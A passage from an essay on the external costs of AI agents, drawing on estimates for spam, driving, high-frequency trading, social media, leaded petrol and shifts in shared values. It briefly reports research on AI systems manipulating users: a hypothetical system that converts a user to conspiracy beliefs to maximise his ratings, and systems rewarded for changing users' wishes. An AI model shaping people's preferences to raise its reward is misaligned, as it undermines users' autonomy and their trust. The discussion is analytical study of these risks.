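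Some of this convergence is useful, because shared conventions make writing easier to follow. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models writers who choose how closely to follow a language model's style. Writers gain clarity by conforming, but they ignore the value their distinctive style has for others, so they can conform more than is best for everyone. This is again only a model, with simulations on artificial data. It assumes that other people value a writer's distinctiveness and doesn't estimate how much.

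People can express different ideas in similar words, so a claim that their thinking has become more alike needs separate evidence from a claim about their style. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, raises this objection and tests it on code from 61,565 submissions to 285 contests on Kaggle, a website where people in each contest compete to solve the same machine learning problem.

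The growing use of 42 as a random seed is a clear sign of AI's influence. Programs that use random numbers often set a starting value, or seed, so that others can reproduce the results. Programmers have long often chosen 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. Among submissions that set a seed, the share using 42 grew by about 0.3 percentage points a month before ChatGPT and by about 1.2 afterwards, reaching 91.9% in May 2026.

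Burtch then compared submissions to the same contest by their literal code and by their approach to the problem. One measure estimates how many independent ways the submissions differ. By mid-2026, it was about a fifth lower for literal code than the earlier trend implied, but showed no significant change for approach. The code had become more alike mainly in variable names and in routine steps such as loading data and drawing charts, not in the choice of machine-learning method.

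The finding about approach is less secure on Burtch's other measure, the average distance between submissions, where the 95% interval for the change in trend allows a fall of about 15% by mid-2026. Contests with more comments that looked AI-written also had slightly more similar approaches, although the effect was about half as large as for literal code. The study gives good evidence that code can converge without a comparable loss of ideas, but it does not exclude a small loss.

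Kaggle contestants also win by finding something their rivals missed, so variety should survive there. Burtch suggests that they choose the method themselves and let the AI fill in details they don't care about. A deployer who tells an agent only to fix a fault lets it choose the method too. In such routine work, where nobody gains by being different, approaches may converge as much as variable names have on Kaggle.

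## How the external costs of earlier technologies were measured, and why some were recognised late

Much of the evidence on AI agents consists of counts, such as the reports curl receives each day or the new cases in Germany's social courts. Counts don't measure how much other people lose, or whether those losses exceed what deployers gain. Economists have estimated these amounts for email spam, cars, high-speed trading and social media, using a different method for each. Leaded petrol raises the separate problem of delay, since scientists warned about it in the 1920s but governments only began to remove it about fifty years later.

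### Email spam

Spam costs its sender almost nothing and takes a little of each reader's time. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, compared what it earns with what it costs everyone else. Stop Junk Mail (2012), a campaign blog, sets out how they built up the cost:

- Spammers sent about 90 billion messages a day, and 1.2% of them, or about 1.1 billion, reached a person.
- Each of those took five seconds to deal with. At $25 an hour, that comes to just under $14 billion a year.
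- Filters, extra servers and the labour to run them cost another $6.5 billion.

Spam cost other people about $20 billion a year. Spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million, so the cost to others was roughly $100 for every dollar they took in.

The five seconds is little more than a guess. Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012) reports an answer closer to one second, based on informal inquiries, which would cut the cost to users to $2.8 billion and the ratio to about 46 to 1. It also puts spammers' revenue at around $300 million. With both changes, the ratio would be 31 to 1.

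It is also unclear whose costs the $20 billion covers. In their abstract, Rao and Reiley attribute the costs to American firms and consumers, although the revenue is worldwide. *The economics of spam* (Hern, 2012) quotes a passage that treats the cost as worldwide too. If the figure covers only Americans, the true ratio of cost to revenue is higher, and if it covers everyone, $25 an hour overvalues the time of many of the people who delete spam.

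Spam would still be plainly wasteful even if it cost others only 31 times what it earned, but the size of the loss is much less certain. Rao and Reiley note that other authors often cite $50 billion, and Stop Junk Mail mentions an estimate of $130 billion worldwide in 2009. Revenue is also only a rough measure of benefit, since it ignores spammers' expenses and anything their customers gained. The calculation also leaves out the harm from important messages that people missed because a filter caught them.

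Rao and Reiley calculate that without filters people would receive 100 times as much spam, at a cost of over $1 trillion. Digitopoly objects that people would give up email long before spam reached that level. The estimate for today's volume therefore cannot be scaled up in proportion, and the same goes for agents. If enquiries from agents rose a hundredfold, plumbers would stop answering them, but a court would have to keep responding.

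Digitopoly also suggests treating the whole sum as the price of an email system that lets strangers write to one another. Some people might prefer a closed system, but they would lose the messages they want from strangers. That loss matters more for agents than for spam, because the receiver ought to hear many of the agents' requests, such as the widower's claim for his heating allowance. The homeowner's agent, which cost plumbers almost $7 for every dollar it saved her, looks more like a milder case of spam.

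### Driving one more mile

*Automobile Externalities and Policies* (Parry, Walls and Harrington, 2006) estimated what one more mile of driving in the United States costs other people. A corrective tax depends on this marginal cost, which can differ greatly from the average. The paper's central estimates were as follows.

| External cost | Cents per mile | How economists estimate it |
|---|---|---|
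| Congestion | 5.0 | Delay that an extra car causes to other drivers |
| Accidents | 3.0 | Injuries and damage that the driver doesn't pay for |
| Local air pollution | 2.0 | Illness and early deaths from exhaust fumes |
| Oil dependency | 0.6 | Economic risks of relying on oil |
| Global warming | 0.3 | Future damage, discounted to the present |
| **Total** | **10.9** | |

Congestion is the largest cost, although petrol consumption and the climate got more public attention. Between 1980 and 2003, the number of miles driven in American cities rose by 111% while road capacity rose by only 51%, and the average driver's yearly delay grew from 16 hours to 47. The 5 cents a mile is an average over busy and empty roads, so a mile driven in the rush hour costs far more, while one driven on a country road at night delays nobody.

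Economists usually value an hour of travel delay at about half the hourly wage. Rao and Reiley used the full wage for time lost to spam. At half the wage, users would lose $7 billion instead of $14 billion, and the ratio of spam's external costs to the revenue it earns would be about 67 to 1. Any estimate of what people lose when AI agents take up their time will depend on the same choice.

Parry and colleagues put the full cost of road accidents at $433 billion in 2000, or 15.8 cents a mile, but drivers bear much of this themselves when they are hurt. The external part includes injuries to pedestrians and cyclists, medical bills that others pay, and most vehicle damage, since insurance premiums hardly change with the distance someone drives. Recent estimates of the external cost range from 2 to 7 cents a mile.

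To measure the external cost of air pollution from vehicles, researchers estimate how much exhaust ends up in the air people breathe, how many illnesses and deaths it causes, and how much people would pay to avoid those risks. An error at any step carries through to the final figure. One estimate for Los Angeles was 2.3 cents a mile, with a range from 1 to 8 cents.

The figure for global warming depends most on the discount rate. Parry and colleagues' figure of 0.3 cents a mile roughly matches estimates that a ton of carbon does $20 of damage. The Stern Review, a report for the British government, estimated the damage at $311 a ton, mainly because it discounted the future at about 1% a year instead of 3–5%. At $300 a ton, warming would cost 3.4 cents a mile and would be the second-largest cost instead of the smallest.

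At 21 miles to the gallon, the external costs in the table add up to $2.28 a gallon. The best petrol tax is nevertheless only $1.11, because much of people's response to dearer petrol is to buy more efficient cars, which cause just as much congestion per mile. Parry and colleagues use this formula:

tax = *E*ꜰ + *βfE*ᴍ

Here *E*ꜰ is the external cost of the fuel itself (18 cents a gallon), *E*ᴍ is the external cost of driving (10 cents a mile), *β* is the share of the fall in petrol use that comes from driving less (0.4), and *f* is miles per gallon. Cars would average about 23.2 miles per gallon at the new price, so the tax is 18 + 0.4 × 23.2 × 10, or about 111 cents. The actual tax was 40 cents.

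Agent runs vary much more than miles driven do. A run that sorts holiday photographs places almost no burden on other people, while one that sends a court a 4,000-page letter can occupy a judge for more than a week. An average over all runs would be a poor estimate for either. For cars, more than nine-tenths of the external cost comes from the driving, not the fuel, and depends heavily on where and when people drive. Similarly, the amount of computing an agent uses may be a poor guide to the burden it places on others.

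The table also omits some costs. Parry and colleagues could not quantify oil's effect on foreign policy, and they disagree with studies that count free parking as an external cost of driving. They mention that pedestrian deaths per mile driven fell by 84% over four decades, partly because fewer people walk. This looks like an improvement in accident statistics, but the table does not measure how far pedestrians lost the use of streets to cars.

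### Races to trade first

When news moves the price of S&P 500 futures in Chicago, a fund in New York that tracks the same index is wrongly priced until its price catches up. The first trader to react can buy at the old price and sell at the new one. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, found that the typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 milliseconds in 2011, while the profit from each one hardly changed. Firms had spent heavily to get faster, including about $300 million on a cable that cut the round trip between the two cities by three milliseconds. This spending affected which firms made the profits but did little to change how much profit was available.

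Measuring such races is difficult because ordinary market records show only the trades that went through. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* compares this to seeing the winner of a race but not the losers. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used 2.2 billion messages that firms exchanged with the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015, including orders that arrived too late. They identified a race when several firms tried to trade the same shares at almost the same instant and some of them failed.

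The average race was worth about half of the smallest amount by which a share price can move, but races were so frequent that together they acted like a tax of about 0.5 basis points, or 50 cents on every $10,000 of shares traded. Six firms accounted for over 80% of the wins and losses. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that a market designed to prevent these races would reduce the cost of liquidity, which is roughly what investors pay to trade immediately, by 17%. Extrapolating from one exchange, they put the sums at stake in share markets worldwide at about $5 billion a year.

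The $5 billion is the prize firms compete for, so it doesn't directly measure waste. If firms spent $3 billion a year on cables and engineers to win it, society would lose what those people and materials could have produced. The other $2 billion would be a transfer from slower traders to faster ones. Society would lose more if the extra cost put investors off worthwhile trades.

An online marketplace could use a similar method to study the race between the two shops whose agents rewrite product listings. It would need to log every rewrite, including those that gained no customers, and then exclude the ones that help customers. Stock exchanges have an easier task because hardly anyone benefits when a price adjusts a few thousandths of a second sooner.

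### Leaving social media alone or together

Economists often measure the value of a free product by asking how much people would have to be paid to give it up. This method can mislead if life without the product gets worse as more people use it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested for this with American college students who used TikTok or Instagram. For each of three situations, they asked every student to put a price on deactivating an account for four weeks.

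| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Student leaves alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| Student leaves after researchers have offered to pay the other participants to leave | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participants leave together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Share of users who would rather the platform did not exist | 60% | 46% |

To encourage honest answers, a computer drew an offer for each student. Students whose minimum price was below the offer would receive the full offer, and those whose minimum was above it would not take part. Overstating the minimum could therefore make a student miss an offer worth accepting, but it could not raise the payment.

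The average TikTok user would lose $55 if only they left, but gain $24 if everybody did. Being without TikTok is thus $79 worse when others still use it. This $79 is an external cost that users impose on anyone who leaves. The usual method of valuing a product, which measures how much money people would need to give it up, counts this cost as part of the product's value, because people want more money when being without the product is worse. A company can therefore make its product look more valuable by making life harder for people who don't have it. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of the green bubbles that mark messages from people without an iPhone.

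Students who used TikTok despite wanting it gone most often gave fear of missing out as the reason. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average amount students would pay for everyone to leave TikTok rises to $43 when non-users are included.

When Bursztyn and colleagues put the same questions to another group of students about map apps, the students wanted to keep them, even if everyone would give them up together. This suggests that the earlier answers did not simply reflect a dislike of technology companies. A bigger concern is that only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused may have valued the platforms more. In a hypothetical question about Instagram, 57% of the willing users preferred a world without it, compared with 39% of the unwilling. Weighting the two groups by size gives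 about 47%, so the trap does not disappear. But the final samples were small, at 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users, and the students answered during the summer break, when they had less chance to meet in person.

Researchers could ask job seekers the same questions about agents. A job seeker might pay $50 a month for an agent while her rivals have one, but also pay $20 for nobody to have one. Her subscription would then be poor evidence that agents make applicants better off. To find the full external cost, researchers would also have to ask the employers who read the applications. A four-week trial could not reveal losses of skill that take years to appear.

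### Leaded petrol from the first warnings to the bans

In December 1921, Thomas Midgley of General Motors discovered that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from "knocking", a fault that wasted power. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In 1922, before the fuel went on sale, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that he feared lead dust from exhausts would collect along busy roads (Rosner and Markowitz, *A "Gift of God"?*, 1985).

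In October 1924, five workers died after making tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive, at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. Dozens more fell ill, and many hallucinated. New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol, and the manufacturer suspended sales the following spring. The Surgeon General, America's chief public health official, then appointed a committee of experts, which examined 252 men, including drivers and garage workers. It reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed. The committee also warned that harm might still appear with wider use and longer experience, and recommended further research.

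For the next four decades, lead in petrol met little official resistance. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as people would naturally have. In 1979 the paediatrician and psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and his colleagues measured the lead in children's shed milk teeth. Children with the most lead scored about four points lower on an intelligence test than those with the least, although none had obvious symptoms.

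By then, the United States had begun to remove lead from petrol, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet limits on other pollutants. Large petrol stations therefore had to sell unleaded fuel from 1974. Between 1976 and 1980, the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than a third, closely following the decline in leaded petrol. This was strong evidence that petrol, and not just old paint, was a major source of the lead.

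In 1985 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the benefits of removing most of the remaining lead from petrol would be more than ten times the cost to refiners. Without the uncertain effects on adults' blood pressure, the estimated benefits were still about three times the cost. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and the European Union followed in 2000. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

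### Why governments took so long

One explanation is that the symptoms were slow and easy to miss. The concentrated additive killed workers within days, but exhaust fumes lowered children's test scores by only a few points, which no doctor could have detected in a single child. Researchers had to compare large groups, and everyone had some exposure. Studies of lost skill could face the same problem if nearly every trainee uses an agent. Unless somebody measures what trainees learn before agents are widely used, it will be harder to know what they would have learned without one.

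In 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before the public noticed. The slow symptoms made his prediction hard to confirm, but they don't explain why so few people tried to confirm it.

Historians of the industry put more weight on who controlled the research. General Motors paid for the first government tests, which the US Bureau of Mines carried out. Rosner and Markowitz report that the bureau agreed to get approval from the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the lead additive, before publishing its results. Much of the later research came from Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, who ran an industry-funded laboratory. Kehoe maintained that some lead in the body was natural and that adults could safely get rid of small amounts. He mainly studied workers and adult volunteers,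 so his research was unlikely to detect an effect on children's intelligence.

Still, the 1926 committee's members came mostly from universities and public health, and it also let sales resume. Industry control better explains what happened next, when the seller did most of the further research that the committee wanted.

A third explanation is the burden of proof. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive a "gift of God" and argued in 1925 that fears alone were not a reason for the country to give it up. Henderson and other critics thought the company should have to show it was safe. Once the authorities had accepted Howard's view, uncertainty worked in Ethyl's favour. The company had the most money for research but little reason to look for harm. In 1976 a federal appeals court ruled in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* that regulators could limit lead in petrol because it posed a significant risk,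 without first proving that it had injured particular people.

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) also treats leaded petrol as a failure to act on available evidence. Needleman, who co-wrote the chapter, had spent years in dispute with the lead industry, so it is partly a participant's account. However, the deaths, the 1926 report and the long gap in independent research are well documented.

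All three explanations have some force, and they reinforced one another. Of the three, the burden of proof would have been the easiest for governments to change in 1926, because that required no new science. But no study at that time could have proved leaded petrol harmless over fifty years, and the makers of many safe products could not have met that standard either.

### Warnings that came to nothing

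Anyone who looks back from a disaster will usually find somebody who predicted it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out judge that outcome to have been more likely than other people do. A history of leaded petrol can therefore make Henderson's case in 1925 look stronger than it was. It also leaves out the people who warned just as confidently about harmless products.

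Suppose 20 of 1,000 new products cause serious hidden harm. Scientists warn about 18 of those 20, but also about 98 of the 980 harmless ones. A book about the disasters would correctly report that 90% of them came with an early warning, even though only 18 of the 116 warnings, or about 16%, were right.

Even so, acting on the warnings may be worthwhile. If restricting a product costs $10 million and each disaster costs $100 million, restricting all 116 products would cost $1.16 billion and prevent $1.8 billion of harm. If each restriction costs $20 million, the total rises to $2.32 billion and ignoring the warnings would be better. The right response therefore depends on the share of warnings that prove correct, the cost of restricting a safe product and the cost of ignoring a correct warning. Acting early costs less where a trial or an easily lifted limit would show whether a warning is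 correct.

The 2013 *Late lessons* volume addresses this objection in a chapter on false alarms by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner. They examined 88 cases that critics of regulation had described as needless precaution and concluded that only four were clear false alarms. One was the American swine flu campaign of 1976, in which over 40 million people received a vaccine against an epidemic that never came. Another was saccharin, a sweetener that caused cancer in rats through a process that doesn't occur in people.

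Hansen and Tickner counted a warning as a false alarm only if a government had acted on it and later evidence had shown that the action was unnecessary, so the 5% figure is not the share of all warnings that are mistaken. They classed many of the other cases as still undecided, and some had never led to regulation. Warnings that were ignored and then forgotten are even less likely to appear on such a list. The study shows that many well-known stories of needless precaution are weaker than they look, but it does not show how often a new warning is right.

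Replacing a harmful product can cause new harm. Some refiners replaced the lead in petrol with MTBE, another additive that improved combustion, but MTBE leaked from storage tanks and contaminated groundwater. The European Environment Agency's first *Late lessons* volume, from 2001, includes a case study on MTBE.

Economists' estimates have a similar selection problem because economists tend to study activities that already look harmful. The map apps in Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment are a useful exception, since the same method found no trap there. Research on agents would need similar comparisons, measuring services where nobody has complained as well as those already overloaded with requests.

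## When a change in shared values is a cost

The estimates for spam, driving and leaded petrol all assume that people's preferences stayed roughly the same. Rising lead levels, for example, didn't make people like lead. A change in shared values is harder to assess because it alters the preferences that economists would use to measure the harm.

The argument that such a change can be an external cost of AI agents has four premises:

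1. The use of many agents changes what people value.
2. Each deployer adds too little to the change for anyone to notice.
3. The change is a loss to the people it affects.
4. No price reflects that loss, so deployers ignore it.

Experiments are needed to measure how much agents change people's values, but it is easy to see how they could, and why no single deployer would notice the change or pay for it. It is much harder to show that the change is a loss, because the agents may already have changed the values of the people judging it.

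### Small shifts in what people expect

A plumber who answered enquiries the same evening used to seem prompt. Once most of his competitors have agents that reply within seconds, customers think him slow, and he may come to agree. Bate and Lloyd (2026), in *AI can slowly shift an organisation's core principles*, describe the same shift in small businesses, where responsiveness may come to mean replying instantly rather than carefully. They also imagine a manager who has a model draft an employee's performance feedback. The manager avoids a hard conversation, but it becomes less clear whose judgement the feedback expresses. In these cases nobody has broken a rule, and each user is glad of the help. Bate and Lloyd's article is an opinion piece, and its examples are illustrations rather than findings.

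*Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) lists six ways technology changes morals. It can add options, change the cost of a decision, enable new relationships, change what people in a relationship expect of each other, shift the balance of power between them, and change how people see a situation. Contraception is the paper's main example of a changed cost. It cut the yearly risk of pregnancy from over 85% to under 5% by some estimates, and sex outside marriage went from shameful to widely accepted. Cheap agents would change morals mainly by changing costs and expectations, as in the plumber example. Danaher and Sætra also suggest, as a hypothesis to explore, that technology tends to lower the immediate cost of a choice while raising costs that come later or go unnoticed.

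Economists usually take people's preferences as given. Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, reviewed evidence that markets and other economic institutions help form them. He uses "preferences" broadly, to include values and habits, and thinks people acquire most of them as they acquire an accent, without choosing to. In one experiment he describes, researchers gave people different sets of tasks for less than four hours and never mentioned family or politics. The tasks still changed participants' attitudes on apparently unrelated matters, including abstract values about the individual and society. Bowles adds that nobody knows how long such changes last after their causes are gone.

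He also distinguishes a change in values from a change in behaviour. Someone who insults strangers online, where he faces no consequences, but is courteous at dinner may have the same values as before. His values have changed only if he has the new attitude in other situations too.

Small individual shifts can add up if they go in the same direction. If 2% of the people who held a value gave it up each year and nobody took it up, a third would have abandoned it after twenty years. If as many people took it up as gave it up, the number holding it would stay the same. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) had language models play people with assigned values and talk to one another. By the paper's strict measure, only 1.9% of the characters played by GPT-4o shifted during their conversations, and 6.4% of those played by the least stable model. The values of the simulated populations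 still differed systematically from the intended mix. Real people may behave quite differently, but the result is a reason not to judge a population by how stable its members look.

Changes in shared values go unpriced because, as Bowles points out, contracts capture hardly any of the effects that a person's values have on others. A norm of generosity benefits a person's neighbours, for example, and a taste for smoking harms them. He concludes that institutions cause "a kind of market failure" when they shape preferences. He means that the market has no tendency to produce the values that are best for everyone, not that it produces bad ones. If agents make customers impatient, every plumber in town loses evenings to answering messages, and no agent's owner pays for that time. Economists could measure that part of the cost in hours without deciding whether impatience is a vice. Agents could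 equally make people more considerate, in which case deployers would run too few of them.

### Ideas that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect harmful changes in particular. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, they argue that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI takes over human roles in each, without any sudden seizure of power. They treat beliefs, practices, values and works of art as cultural variants that compete to spread, much as genes do.

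Until now, an idea could last only if people held it and passed it on, which loosely tied culture to human welfare. Useful ideas, such as recipes or ways to settle disputes, often spread because they helped the communities that adopted them. Harmful ideas also spread, by exploiting fears and weaknesses, but the damage was limited because a creed that forbade farming, for example, would disappear when its followers starved.

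Machines that write, recommend and read can loosen this tie, because the same creed could survive in texts that agents write, other agents summarise and later models learn from, whatever happened to its believers. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to favour ideas that machines can easily understand and pass on. They also expect culture to change faster, which would leave societies less time to learn to resist a harmful idea. *Cognition spaces* (2026) observes that for most of history ideas could exist only in human minds and institutions, which limited how far they spread.

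Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and those texts became training data for other models. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, would slip into a similar character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the harm was small. Sydney is also a weak example of an idea spreading without people, since people found it fascinating and spread it themselves.

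The old safeguard was never strong, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge. Bowles mentions extreme forms of blood revenge, which long persisted although they harmed the societies that practised them. New ideas from machines can also be good for people. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) cites research on the board game Go, where surprising moves by AI programs led human players to play better and more inventively.

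People also still choose which machines to use. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes this as a second process of selection, in which human preferences shape how machines behave. It worked against the Sydney character, which companies now usually adjust their models to suppress. But deployers make most of these choices, and they choose what suits them. An agent that pleases its owner would easily be selected even if it made everyone else ruder.

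Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist, and he finds it implausible that a society would slide into catastrophe without serious opposition. Resistance to after-hours work email is a small example. Danaher and Sætra report that smartphones created an expectation of prompt replies at all hours, and that some countries have since made it illegal for employers to demand such replies. There would have been no campaign against this if employees had stopped valuing their evenings.

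### A loss of four or a gain of four

Suppose people in a small town used to ask their neighbours to explain an official letter or look at a noisy boiler, and now mostly ask agents. People who grew up before agents value being needed, while those who grew up with agents value not being a burden. One person from each group rates both versions of the town out of ten.

| | Earlier town | Later town | Change |
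|---|---|---|---|
| Person with the old values | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| Person with the new values | 5 | 9 | +4 |

The change is a loss of 4 or a gain of 4, depending on who judges it. A survey could easily miss this disagreement. If researchers asked residents to rate their town before agents arrived and again a generation later, they would get a 10 and then a 9, and might report a slight decline. But the two groups rated the town by different values, so the difference between their ratings is a poor measure of whether it got better or worse. The meaning of words can also change. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025) describes how medical technology changed morals partly by introducing concepts such as "brain death". Residents asked about "good neighbours" might likewise understand the phrase differently in each period.

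The loss caused by agents also depends on what would have happened without them. If young people were already moving away and the town would have dropped to 7 anyway, judged by the old values, agents account for a loss of 1, not 4.

In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) calls cultural harm from AI self-concealing. People notice when they lose their jobs, but a change in what they want just feels like wanting something else. Sahoo therefore wants governments to require approval for new kinds of cultural AI before release. This difficulty is real, but the same reasoning would apply to any moral change, including the best ones. For example, people who no longer approve of duelling don't miss it. People would be content whether a change had corrupted or improved them, so their contentment isn't evidence of either.

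Some of the loss remains visible because people's values change at different speeds. If 300 of the town's 1,000 residents keep the old values, each of them loses 4 points and can say so. They did not agree to the change and nobody compensates them, so their loss is an external cost in the ordinary sense. It is harder to decide how to assess the change for the other 700, which we would need to do to judge it as a whole.

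The same problem arises for designers who want an AI system to serve one person well. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine an AI system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob rates the first one at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings, each counted as he gives it, will convert him, because the sum is positive from the third theory onward. Carroll and colleagues note that changing the story can make the same influence look desirable. The numbers would be the same if the system were teaching mathematics to a student who hates it at first and then comes to love it.

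### Five standards for judging the change

Two earlier changes can serve as tests. The first is the acceptance of careers for married women, which most readers will welcome. According to research cited by Danaher and Sætra, washing machines and ready-made meals freed time for paid work, although other researchers argue that rising standards of cleanliness used up the time saved. Bowles notes that feminist values spread quickly as more women took jobs. The second is the weaker expectation of privacy that followed social media, which most readers probably regret. Bate and Lloyd write that what once seemed intrusive now seems normal to many younger users.

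| Standard | Careers for married women | Weaker expectation of privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier values | Loss, to the many who disapproved | Loss |
| Later values | Gain | Little or no loss |
| Values people would endorse on reflection | Gain | Probably a loss |
| Fairness of the process | Mixed | Loss |
| Variety kept for later choice | Gain | Loss |

**Earlier values.** Judging a change by the values people held before it gives most readers the answer they expect on privacy but the wrong one on careers. This standard cannot recognise moral progress, because a society that disapproves of something will see its spread as a decline. It would also be a poor rule for AI systems to follow. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that methods for making AI act on human values tend to treat those values as fixed, although they change. An assistant built on the common opinions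 of 1950 might have steered a girl who asked about medicine towards nursing. Carroll and colleagues call the result "lock-in".

If we judge a change by people's **later values**, we approve of women's careers, but also of whatever happened to privacy. We would also have to say that a company benefited its customers if it made them content with worse service. Carroll and colleagues find that judging an AI system by its users' final wishes rewards it for changing those wishes, which may be much easier than satisfying the original ones. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the related point that we cannot tell from satisfied stated preferences whether a system respected what people want or shaped it.

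**Values people would endorse on reflection.** This standard relies on the judgment of people who know the facts and have thought carefully, rather than on the values of the earlier or later society. Much of the opposition to women's careers relied on false beliefs about what women could do, so it would probably not survive reflection. Many people who are relaxed about privacy might object if they knew who buys their data. The standard gives the answer most readers would give in both cases, though perhaps too easily, since anyone can attribute their own opinions to imaginary people who have thought harder.

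Reflection also works best where people disagree about facts. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that relying on informed preferences avoids the deeper question of what to do when someone's values change. The two residents of the town might know everything about agents and still disagree, because she likes to be needed and he hates asking for help. Reflection would then leave the −4 and +4 unchanged.

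**Fairness of the process.** One can examine how people's values changed instead of comparing the old values with the new. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) distinguishes satisfying a preference that a system induced from fulfilling a commitment that a person holds knowingly, endorses on reflection and can revise. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) uses the term "manipulation externality" for the clearest unfair case, in which one party strategically alters how another's preferences form. An example would be a company that trained its agent to make users lonely and dependent.

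Most of the shifts that cheap agents might cause would be unintended. Nobody set out to make the plumber's customers impatient, for example. A stricter rule, that people must agree to any change in their values, would condemn almost every change, because people choose so few of their values. A more workable test is whether people could see the change coming, argue about it and avoid it without too much hardship. The shift towards women having careers partly passes this test. People debated it publicly for a long time, but Danaher and Sætra note that the new option became an expectation, which put pressure on women who preferred to stay at home. The change in privacy does worse, since people agreed to terms they had not read, and friends' photographs exposed even those who never joined social media.

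If nobody can be sure which values are best, there is a case for preserving several so that people can change their minds later. Sahoo compares a variety of cultures to a variety of species, which helps an ecosystem survive shocks. Women's careers added a way of life and mostly left the old one available. The loss of privacy is harder to undo, because people cannot take back information that others have copied.

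However, variety is not always good. The abolition of slavery removed an option, and nobody should want it back. Danaher and Sætra describe a similar dispute among philosophers over whether freedom depends on how many options a person has or on how valuable those options are. Measuring variety still requires a value judgement about which ways of life are worth keeping.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards for AI systems, several of them close to these, and found a serious flaw in every one. Some encouraged influence that people would not want. Others were so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable choice. One of these allows a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction when judged by every set of values a person might come to hold. Agents in the town would fail that test because the resident with the old values ends up worse off.

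Process and variety still have a practical advantage over the other three, because people can check them while the change is going on. A town can find out whether someone can still get a form explained without an agent, even if residents disagree about whether neighbourliness is better than independence. If people could neither see a change coming nor reverse it, there is good reason to treat it as a probable cost, even before anyone can estimate its size. The case for calling it a cost is weak if they argued about it openly and can still go back.

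### Schools, farms and printing presses

Earlier social changes probably altered people's values more than agents have, and few people consented to them. Bowles describes one account in which compulsory schooling spread because growing markets needed workers who could communicate precisely with strangers. Children, who had no say in the change, began learning from specialists instead of their families, and culture became more uniform. Factory work, city life and the decline of religion also changed what people cared about, mostly in ways nobody planned.

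This history shows that values were changing long before AI arrived. It is also hard to argue that unplanned change is always bad, since many of the values readers hold today came from it. But a harmful change is still an external cost, just as soot from a new factory is still pollution even though older factories produced it too. And if agents change values within a few years instead of several generations, people will have less time to notice and respond.

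Another reply is that values may follow social change more than they cause it. When people took up farming thousands of years ago, it became possible to store wealth and rule over large settled populations, and attitudes that suited such societies spread. People probably did not take up farming because they had stopped believing in equality. Technology has often played some part in moral change, and *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* (Hopster et al.) studies four radical cases. But values also vary for reasons unrelated to technology, and the differences can last. Vegetarianism has been much more common in India than in China for centuries, with large consequences for animals.

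If values mainly follow economic conditions, residents who miss their neighbours lose just as much, but a remedy aimed at changing values may fail. For example, a campaign to encourage neighbourliness would achieve little in a town where everyone has an agent but no free time.

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) questions whether machines are replacing people in culture at all. It describes a language model as a way for people to use what other people have written, like print or a library, rather than as an intelligent agent. It also compares a model to a market. A price summarises what millions of buyers and sellers know, leaving out most of the detail, and a model does something similar with text. Someone who asks a model for help with a job application is in effect drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

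On this view, people still host every idea and the model is a new route between them, so the tie that Kulveit and colleagues describe would change but not break. This fits a model that drafts a letter for one person to send to another. It is less convincing for agents that write to other agents and act on the replies, possibly without any person reading the messages.

Models could still do harm if they are a cultural technology, and Farrell and colleagues say that this view implies larger potential effects. Printing helped bring about the Enlightenment and the French Revolution. Farrell and colleagues leave open whether models will make culture more uniform or more fragmented. Models are most accurate about what is common in their training data, which favours uniformity, but people could build systems in which models with different perspectives argue with one another.

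The comparison also gives reason to doubt that societies adapt on their own. Editors, peer review and libel laws tempered the effects of print, and deposit insurance and financial regulators did the same for markets. Farrell and colleagues stress that these institutions took long, deliberate effort to create and worked with varying success.

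## Earlier technologies that changed what people value

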